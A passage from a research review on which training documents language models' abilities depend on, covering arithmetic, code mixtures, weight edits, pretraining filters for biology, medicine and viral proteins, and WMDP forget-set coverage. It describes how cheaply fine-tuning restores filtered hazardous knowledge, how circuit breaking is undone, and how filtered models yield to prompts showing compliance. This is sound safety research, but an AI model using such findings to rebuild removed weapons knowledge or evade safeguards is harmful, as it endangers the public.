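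| Task | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 41% | 73 |
| Addition | 89% | 16 |
| Years to months | 57% | 59 |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 |

Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned it as a rule. But a perfect score leaves no room for a gap, so this result can't show that frequency had no effect.

Memorized answers could explain the gap in multiplication. The test multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, so a complete table has about 5,000 products of roughly 12 bits each. The table would fit in about 30,000 of the model's 6 billion parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts repeated often in training.

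Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and there are other explanations. One is that small and round numbers, which dominate ordinary text (*Numeracy in Large Language Models*, 2026), are also easier to multiply. Another is that frequency affects how well a model represents each number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that the precision of these representations explains a large part of models' errors in elementary arithmetic. If rarer numbers have less precise representations, a model could apply the right procedure and still get the wrong answer.

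Even the rarer numbers in the test appear millions of times in the Pile, so whichever explanation is right, the gap doesn't mean that arithmetic depends on few documents. The result suggests that GPT-J lacked a fully general procedure, but a developer could not list the documents behind the arithmetic ability it did have.

### Between a table and a rule

A model can't store a table of answers for longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model can have seen almost none of those sums in training.

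The models made more errors as the numbers grew longer, but most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carried a one from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10. These two kinds made up 63 percent of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-5, 88 percent by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 92 percent by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

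Carry errors also occurred largely independently of each other. If a model has a probability p of error at each close carry, and a sum has n of them, the probability of getting them all right is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For example, a model with a 2 percent error rate at each close carry would get through four of them 92 percent of the time, but through nineteen only 68 percent of the time. An unreliable procedure would fail in this way, whereas missing table entries would not explain why the errors cluster at carries. But these models were much more capable than GPT-J, so their errors can't establish how GPT-J did its sums.

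Studies of smaller models' internal workings have found that they do arithmetic using something between a table of memorised answers and a general rule. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises work by Nikankin and colleagues, who describe this method as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. For 23 + 45, one neuron might favour answers between 60 and 75 and another might favour answers that end in 8. Only 68 fits both patterns. Disabling these neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

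Such shortcuts may not extend to unfamiliar numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines a model with 1 billion parameters after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The last digit of each number being added was easy to read from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of the sum was nearly absent. The model had learned local patterns but no rule that worked beyond its training range. A model like this could do better on common numbers without having stored any answers.

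### Do answers follow phrase counts?

Kandpal and colleagues' document counts predicted whether a model knew a fact. To compare facts with procedures in a similar way, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, matched phrases in questions with phrases in answers. In a translation from English to Spanish, for example, they paired "results of the vote" with "resultados de la votación". They then counted how often the phrases occurred in the Pile and computed

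$$P(s_y \mid s_x) = \frac{C(s_x, s_y)}{C(s_x)}$$

Here sₓ is the phrase from the question and s_y is the phrase from the answer. C(sₓ, s_y) counts documents that contain both, and C(sₓ) counts appearances of the question phrase. If a model's answers reflect the phrase statistics of its corpus, the model should give a high probability to answer phrases with a high ratio.

They tested this on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. For trivia questions, the rank correlation between the corpus ratio and the model's probability exceeded 0.35 with the better of two phrase lengths, and it rose with model size. The correlation was not significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it weakened as models grew. It was stronger for subjects that mainly need knowledge than for those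 that need reasoning when the phrases had three words, but about equal when they had five.

These results support the contrast, but the mathematics result is weak evidence. Pythia solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so it had barely learned the procedure. Phrase matching would also miss most documents that teach a method with different words and numbers. A low correlation therefore shows that a model's output doesn't track how often those phrases appear, but not how many documents taught the method.

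Performance on all four tasks still improved with the number of matching phrases, at least in the larger models. For GSM8K, performance was measured by how similar the written solutions were to the correct ones, because there were too few correct answers to compare. Translation was better from French, which had the most matching phrases of the six languages tested, than from Hungarian, which had the fewest. So a procedure can depend on the amount of relevant text even if its outputs don't follow the frequencies of particular phrases. For translation, much of that text is easy to recognise by its language, so the dependence is partly topic-confined.

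Wang and colleagues also estimated influence by multiplying gradients, using 50 documents per test example. Documents with matching phrases had the most influence on trivia, less on MMLU, and the least on translation. This result agrees with the phrase counts, but the method has the same weaknesses as other influence scores.

Later work supports the result for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts recall across languages, and that this relationship appears early in training and grows stronger.

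### Replacing text with code

Ruis and colleagues found that code was influential for reasoning, which suggests that a model could learn some reasoning from code instead of ordinary text. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, first released in 2024. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and varied how much of the data was code. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on no code.

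| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% better | 3.4% worse |
| 75% | No clear loss | 31% worse |
| 100% | 18.3% worse | 86% worse |

The model trained on 75 percent code was trained on only a quarter as much ordinary text as the model with no code. It scored almost a third lower on world knowledge but apparently no lower on reasoning. The simplest explanation is that code rarely states the answers to trivia questions but teaches some of the same reasoning as text. If so, removing one source of a procedure may have little effect while another remains.

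The size of the contrast may be misleading. The knowledge tests use open-ended questions, so a model without the relevant facts scores close to zero. Many reasoning tests are multiple choice, so guessing alone can score well above zero. An 18 percent drop in reasoning scores could therefore understate the loss of ability.

This design also can't separate the benefit of adding code from the harm of removing text. In another experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text. It scored 8.8 percent higher on reasoning but about 14 percent lower on knowledge than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. So code improved reasoning even though it replaced more than half the text.

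Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) addressed the problem in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* with two designs. One replaced text with code, and the other added code while keeping the amount of text fixed. More code helped with tasks that require combining known parts in new ways. It hurt world knowledge even when the amount of text stayed the same, so the loss of text documents can't be the only reason that knowledge suffers. Competition for limited space in the weights may be another, as in Gu and colleagues' account.

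The benefit for reasoning is less consistent. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compares existing models and finds that those trained on more code tend to do worse on several tests of reasoning in ordinary language. It puts a reasonable balance at 15 to 25 percent code. Existing models also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The effect of code also depends on the kind of reasoning. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that models with 1 billion parameters did worse on common sense about physical objects when trained on more code, but better on social questions. It compares only three shares of code and says that such findings may not hold for larger models.

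### Facts need more room

Another test asks whether an ability benefits more from a larger model or from more training data. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computing power. The cost of training is approximately

$$B \approx 6pt$$

where B is the number of arithmetic operations, p is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. With a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model means halving the amount of data. At the smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 100 million parameters could train on 10 billion tokens, but one with 200 million could train on only 5 billion.

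For each budget, they looked for the model size that best predicted the answers to knowledge questions and to programming tasks. Across the 19 datasets they used, the best size was larger for knowledge questions than for programming tasks, which benefited more from extra data. Changing the share of relevant training data changed the best size for both, but knowledge questions still needed more parameters when the shares were equal.

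Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. A model can use one pattern for thousands of programs, but the birthplaces of a thousand poets are mostly separate pieces of information. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that different factual questions draw on different documents. The difficulty of compressing facts doesn't show that each fact depends on few documents, since a fact repeated a million times in the training data still has to be stored separately from other facts.

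The comparison also uses programming to represent reasoning in general, but programming requires facts too. Tests in Python alone favoured more data especially strongly, while tests that included less common languages favoured somewhat larger models, perhaps because the models had to memorise more details of languages that were rare in their training data. The researchers tested equal shares of data only at the smallest budget, because doing so at larger budgets would have meant training more than a thousand models.

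### Deleting weights that few inputs use

The most direct challenge to grouping arithmetic with other procedures comes from editing a trained model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B by deleting the parts of its weights that few inputs use.

To find those parts, they estimated curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move. Weights that store a single passage have high curvature for that passage but hardly matter for other text. Averaged over about 20 million tokens, their curvature almost disappears. Weights that many inputs share keep a higher average. The edit rebuilds each chosen weight matrix from its high-curvature parts:

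$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Each term connects a pattern v_j in the layer's input to a pattern u_i in its output, with strength C_ij. Its estimated curvature is how strongly v_j appears in typical inputs multiplied by how strongly u_i appears in the gradients at the layer's output. S is the set of terms with the highest estimated curvature, with enough terms to make up 60 percent of the total. In three late layers, the researchers kept the terms in S and deleted the others.

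| Ability | Share of the original score that survived |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Facts and logical reasoning differ as the hypothesis suggests, but performance on mathematics fell even more than factual recall. Accuracy on another test, which used multi-step arithmetic, fell from 29 to 12 percent, while accuracy in evaluating logical expressions rose from 76 to 81 percent.

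In one example, the edited model could still plan a solution but made an arithmetic mistake. The problem gave the number of sheep in one city and described how many more there were in two others. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added them up to 220, while the original model gave the correct total of 260.

Merullo and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model had memorised its sums. Precise calculation might depend on a delicate general mechanism that few other tasks use, which would give the same results with their method. Accuracy in counting objects also fell from 62 to 40 percent, so the damage extended beyond addition and multiplication.

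Facts also differed widely from one another. Knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. The researchers ordered the relations only roughly by frequency, using a measure of how regularly an earlier model represented each one. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links this measure to how often the names appear together.

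The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers used memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold, so other settings might have given a different order of losses.

They compared the curvature edit with an unlearning method trained on a forget set of about 500 memorised passages. The unlearning method cut exact recitation of other passages from the same corpus from nearly 100 percent to 6 percent, but the model still completed 60 percent of a set of historical quotations. After the curvature edit, the model recited 3 percent of the passages exactly and completed 16 percent of the quotations. The forget set was much more representative of similar passages than of memorised text in general.

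### Where the methods agree and conflict

Studies of phrase counts, mixtures of code and text, model size and edits to the weights all suggest that recalling a fact depends on something more specific than most reasoning does. These studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than another set of influence scores would be. But they don't show that facts depend on only a few documents, because the facts that survived the weight edit best were apparently common ones, which appear in a great many documents.

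The main conflict is over arithmetic. GSM8K falls with translation in the phrase counts, but mathematics falls below factual recall in the weight edit. The two studies may measure different parts of the same task. A worked solution is mostly explanation, which can be worded in many ways, but the final sum has only one right answer. GPT-J's trouble with rarer numbers and the sheep example both concern that calculation. Ruis and colleagues' result for two-step sums is harder to explain by stored answers, because documents that contained the steps apparently had little influence. However, their sums used small numbers, which a model can learn to handle from a huge number of examples.

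The studies also disagree about how much data procedures need. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a method from fewer examples than it needs to memorise a fact, while Roberts and colleagues found that extra data improves programming more than knowledge. Both could be true if a model learns the core of a method quickly and then keeps improving as it trains on new uses of it. Neither study measured how many examples a model needs before it can carry out a procedure.

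Arithmetic also shows that damaging an ability in the weights and removing its sources from the training data are separate problems. Deleting parts of three layers reduced OLMo-2's accuracy at multi-step arithmetic by more than half, but a filter could hardly do the same without removing much of the corpus.

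## What happens when a whole subject is removed before training?

Virology is much easier to filter out of a corpus than arithmetic, since most writing about viruses is easy to recognise. Deleting that writing and training a new model on the rest directly tests which abilities depend on it, without influence scores. If an ability disappears, it depended on something in the deleted text, though perhaps only a small part of it.

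### One document in twelve

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions.

The researchers began their filter with 24,453 research papers, the biology forget set that comes with WMDP. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to extract technical terms such as "phage library" and "Newcastle disease virus" from 15,231 of the papers. After a second round of checks, the list had 6,178 terms, and they deleted every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42 percent of the 410 million web documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36 percent of the documents in the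 final mixture. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final mixture and restored about half of them.

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and the models trained on filtered data repeated a little text to make up the difference. This avoids a flaw in Kandpal and colleagues' deletion test, where the second model also trained for fewer steps.

Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never presents the choices together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a completion of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random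 guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

| Training data | Choices hidden | Choices shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter, milder in the final mixture | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but lost only about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance when the choices were shown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which a biology filter wouldn't remove. With the choices hidden, the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, so the drop was fairly small, and a small remaining ability in the filtered models would be hard to see.

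The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens from the forget set, which amounts to two passes through the papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on examples from a forget set. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking had evidently left the knowledge in the weights, whereas the filtered models had never learned most of it.

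The forget set includes papers from which WMDP's creators wrote test questions, so some of its documents state the answers. The filtered models still recovered slowly when they trained on it. This fits the evidence that a model usually needs many exposures to a fact before it can recall it.

### Using a fact without knowing it

O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models an open-book test. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the forget set. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the abstract.

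The filter had therefore removed stored facts but left the model able to find a fact in a passage and apply it to a question. A model can learn that skill from text on any subject, so the skill depends on a wider range of training documents than the facts do. Merullo and colleagues' weight edit similarly harmed recall more than it harmed answering from a source text.

However, a question that is trivial after reading the abstract mostly tests reading comprehension. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could plan a laboratory procedure from a manual or notice that a step had gone wrong. Those skills might depend on specialist text that the filter also removed.

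Circuit breaking did impair the models' use of biology passages, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of them worked when the researchers both trained a model on the forget set and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in the open-book result for models that users can reach only through the developer. The developer could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

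### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. Maini and colleagues, in *Safety Pretraining*, and Li, Chen and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, both filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of training data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may have to learn what harmful behaviour is before it can reliably avoid it.

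O'Brien and colleagues tested this further on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to corrupt by further training, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

To reconcile these results with their own, they propose that filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents", but not against tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, which need no precise information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

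The hypothesis fits the results, but the two sets of models also differ in size, training and type of test, and nobody filtered one corpus for both a subject and a tendency. There is also some evidence against a sharp distinction between subjects and tendencies. In Coalson and colleagues' toxicity experiment, penalising a small share of tokens worked far better than removing whole documents, so some tendencies may have identifiable sources smaller than a document.

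The keyword filter deleted 34.5 million documents, which is a "small subset" relative to the whole corpus but about 1,400 times the number of documents in the forget set.

### Removing medicine token by token

Deleting whole documents is crude when a subject appears in them only in passing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared deleting documents with deleting single tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

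A small classifier used context to estimate whether each token was medical, since a word like "virus" can refer to disease or computers. The researchers then handled the medical tokens in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also skips that training, but replaces the tokens with a blank marker so the model never reads them.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one does:

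$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_u}, \qquad \text{where } L_f(C_f) = L_u(C_u)$$

C is the computing power used in training, L is the loss on medical articles, and the letters f and u stand for filtered and unfiltered. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures rose with model size. Under the usual training recipe, training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so document filtering left a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and token removal left it level with one of about 20 million. The smallest model in the main experiments was larger than 20 million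 parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure apparently depends on extrapolating the trend to smaller models.

Tests of knowledge also showed a severe loss. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model correctly answered that it comes from food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media contribute to it.

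Single tokens matter because medical text is spread throughout the corpus. Only about 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens, and 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore discarded a good deal of non-medical text and still missed medical remarks in documents about other subjects. Support for medical knowledge looks rather diffuse when counted by document, but most of it is recognisably medical when counted by token.

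Timing mattered too. Rathi and Radford's filter was about ten times less effective when they began filtering only after 40 percent of training. By contrast, Wei and colleagues' model forgot passages that appeared only early in training. The tests differ, but they suggest that models lose general knowledge of a subject more slowly than they forget a particular text.

Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. They explain that such a model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model filtered for toxicity, which is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge, has no such cue, because nearly all the same words remain in harmless sentences in its training data.

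### What slips through

No filter finds everything, and the cost of its mistakes shows how much a model can learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford measured this by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89 percent of tokens, so flipping a tenth of its labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 percent. The first few errors did the most harm, and each additional one did less. One would expect this if medical texts can substitute for one another, so that almost any sample of them teaches much of the subject.

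The researchers found a partial remedy, which was to make the classifier stricter so that it removed nearly all medical tokens along with many harmless ones. Large enough models could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, though every model lost some general ability. Token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could also improve on the poor labels they were trained on.

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford cite this as an example of how little text a model may need, and warn that a sufficiently capable model might likewise learn a dangerous subject from the few samples a filter misses.

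Developers have trouble finding out how many relevant documents they have missed. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their keyword list catches 98 percent of them. If that held for every fact, a fact that appears in 10,000 documents would still appear in about 200 after filtering, which is above the rough threshold of 150 appearances estimated earlier for a much larger corpus. But the test documents were mainly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The keyword list had already flagged the relevant web pages in the test, so the test couldn't reveal web pages that the list had missed. Nobody measured the filter's accuracy on the actual corpus.

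Documents the filter deleted by mistake are easier to spot than those it missed. Even the milder filter deleted a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting source code.

A classifier's test score can also be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built several filters at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They lacked labelled documents, so they tested the filters on documents that a language model had written. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best, but when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained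 on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the drop removed only a third of the model's margin over chance. Other abilities did not drop significantly. The effect on WMDP accuracy was much weaker than O'Brien and colleagues found when they hid the answer choices, but the two results are hard to compare because the models, subjects and question formats differ. The weaker effect could mean that the filter missed many documents, or that the model could still answer some questions using multiple-choice tricks and general chemistry.

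### Viruses in protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, extended the experiment to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing letters. The team trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Databases record the source of each protein, so the researchers could remove a subject much more cleanly than from web text.

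They built four filters of increasing breadth, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. The average loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats.

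Comparing the filters also shows how the damage grows with the amount removed, which most filtering studies don't test. For models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter deleted 0.11 percent of the entries and raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The broadest deleted 4.8 percent, about 42 times as many entries, and raised the loss by 0.161 nats. Most of the measured damage therefore came from removing a very small part of the data.

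But individual viruses differed widely from this average. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78 percent of the added loss among the well-represented families. When a filter removed only some families, the damage was largely limited to those families. Much of the narrow filter's effect thus came from removing the proteins on which the unfiltered models did best. It did not find a few entries that support knowledge of viruses in general. Each family seems to be a separate small subject supported by its own data.

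Some of the models' ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins didn't depend on viral data. The unfiltered models became much better at this from the smallest size to the largest, and models trained without viral proteins improved 36 percent as much. They must have learned this from proteins in other organisms, which share much of the same chemistry. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each size and filter, so small differences may be due to chance.

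### How easily the subject comes back

If a filtered model can regain a subject from a little text, it must have learned much of what it needed from the rest of its training. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models' performance by training them on the removed proteins. Even the largest model needed less than $80 of computing time and no more than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of its original training. They estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could also undo the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. Getting the data may be the main obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the whole WMDP project cost more than $200,000.

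Marosi and Antal tested whether such savings are specific to the missing skill or come from general ability. They took chess models that had never trained on replies to check and trained them on the withheld examples. From its most advanced checkpoint, each model reached the target level with less than 1 percent of the tokens needed to train from scratch, or 3 to 8 percent counting the steps that restart training. A scrambled rule that is just as hard to learn from scratch took the models 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the true rule, so training on ordinary chess had prepared them for the true rule in particular.

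They found the same pattern for a procedural skill in text, programming in Rust. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model after filtering out all but about 3 percent of the documents about Rust, then added the missing documents back. The model regained Rust with a small fraction of the text it would have needed from scratch, presumably because it had already learned so much about programming from other languages. So a model can lack a skill when documents about that subject are removed, even if the skill depends largely on text about other subjects.

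The difference between facts and procedures may explain why some filters are much more durable than others. A model that learns a rule for escaping check, or the grammar of a new programming language, adds one pattern to the many it already has. The biology questions require hundreds of separate facts, and knowing one virus's mutations helps little with another's. But the researchers also measured recovery in different ways, which could produce a similar difference.

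The results conflict on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to regain medicine, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share to regain viral proteins. The conflict may arise partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training, so the same amount of added text counts as a smaller share.

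In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on a corpus with medical text filtered out and mixed in training steps that made medical text less probable. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The extra steps strengthen the safeguard, but the result is weaker evidence of how much models depend on medical documents, because those steps damage the model's medical ability beyond the effect of removing the documents.

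### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some filtering for safety. Public accounts rarely give enough detail to judge how well the filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements several leading developers had made by August 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Chen and colleagues' account, published the same month, gives the method and scores but not the number of documents removed.

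The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexual content. The model's developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms, so this filter apparently did not target hazardous subjects such as virology.

Makers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect plants, animals and other eukaryotes. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Such categories are easy to identify because the databases already sort entries by organism.

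### How many of the documents mattered?

The filtering experiments are good evidence that a model's ability to answer questions about a subject depends mainly on documents about that subject. Removing those documents destroyed much of that ability and left most other abilities intact. If the ability had depended on documents spread through the whole corpus, deleting one document in twelve would have done little. The evidence is strongest for factual knowledge, since the biology and medical tests mostly ask for facts.

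The deletion experiment is much weaker evidence that each fact depends on only a few documents. Deleting 34.5 million documents shows that they contained enough of the model's sources, but it gives only an upper limit on how many the model needed. The real number could be far lower. Suppose each of the 1,076 hidden-choice questions depended on 100 documents of its own, for a total of about 108,000, or 0.3 percent of those deleted. Each fact would then have few sources, even though the subject as a whole had many. The experiment can't distinguish this from a case in which every fact draws on millions of documents about viruses.

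Other results suggest that a short list would not be enough for the whole subject. Two passes through 24,453 papers on exactly the right topics restored the biology knowledge only slowly. In the medical experiments, a small rise in the share of mislabelled tokens made the filter much less effective, so the leftover text must have been able to replace much of what was removed.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget set with false information, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected this to suppress the models' knowledge of the subject further, but it often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological vocabulary helped the models guess. Filtering may therefore have lowered scores partly by making models less familiar with how biologists write, which any of millions of documents could teach.

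Deleting progressively smaller sets and training a model on each remainder would show how many documents have to be removed. O'Brien and colleagues have already trained one such model, using a filter with a much higher threshold that removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents, but it does not appear in their table of results for filtered models. If that model also scored near chance, most of the other deletions were unnecessary. The smaller set would still contain about 3.9 million documents, some 160 times as many as the forget set.

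## How much of a hazardous skill do existing forget sets cover?

WMDP's biology forget set is tiny compared with what a biology filter deletes, but it could still be a useful list of what to leave out of training if it included the documents that teach hazardous skills. One way to check is to count how many of WMDP's own questions the set covers. The set covers a question if a model could learn the answer from one of its documents. The same team wrote the questions and collected the forget sets, so the set should cover these questions better than it covers most other tests of hazardous knowledge.

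### How experts made WMDP

Academics and technical consultants wrote the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024): 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They first set out how a language model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack, then asked what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

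A public collection of dangerous answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the most hazardous information. They therefore treat a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it could help, because a model may know the pieces and be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Even a forget set that covered every question would cover only the pieces of a hazardous skill that were safe to publish.

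The team built the biology forget set from papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers from which they had written the questions. For the cybersecurity set, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for about twenty phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "firmware extraction". A language model, Mixtral, then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking, and the team kept only passages that scored 9 or more. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), one of the organisations behind the project, lists about 1,000 entries for the cybersecurity set on its download page, *WMDP Benchmark*.

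Mixtral was instructed to reject textbooks and other material that discusses hacking without enough detail to carry it out. This favours detailed instructions over explanations of basic ideas, yet 271 of the cybersecurity questions test background knowledge. Li and colleagues made no forget set for chemistry because they were unsure that unlearning it would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities.

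The forget sets are described as approximating WMDP. They are meant to produce an unlearning update that generalises from limited samples, not to list the documents from which models learn hazardous knowledge.

### Matching answers to documents

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this coverage in *SHRED* because their unlearning method, also called SHRED, targets the specific information in a forget set and so can't be expected to remove an answer that the set doesn't contain. In an appendix, they searched the matching forget set for the words of seven or more characters in each correct WMDP answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology questions and 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

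A shared word is weak evidence that a document teaches an answer, so they read the first five matches for cybersecurity.

| What the question asks | Matching word | Where the forget set has it |
|---|---|---|
| Why a Windows account has only one of two kinds of stored password code | special | "Specially", in notes on attacking an Android device's graphics memory |
| What a given macro does | downloads | Web addresses for router software |
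| Where in memory to put a value that guards against an attack | address | A passage about the addresses of network hardware |
| How to start setting up a OneDrive listener in Empire, a hacking tool | uselistener | Instructions for a different kind of listener in Empire |
| What a given program prints | checksum | A debugger's warning about a file |

Only the Empire document is relevant to its question. Hu and colleagues call even that match "analogical", because the document shows the command for one kind of listener and a model would have to infer the one for the other. None of the five documents states the answer to its question. From this sample, they estimate that the forget set covers the knowledge needed for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

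### Testing the estimate

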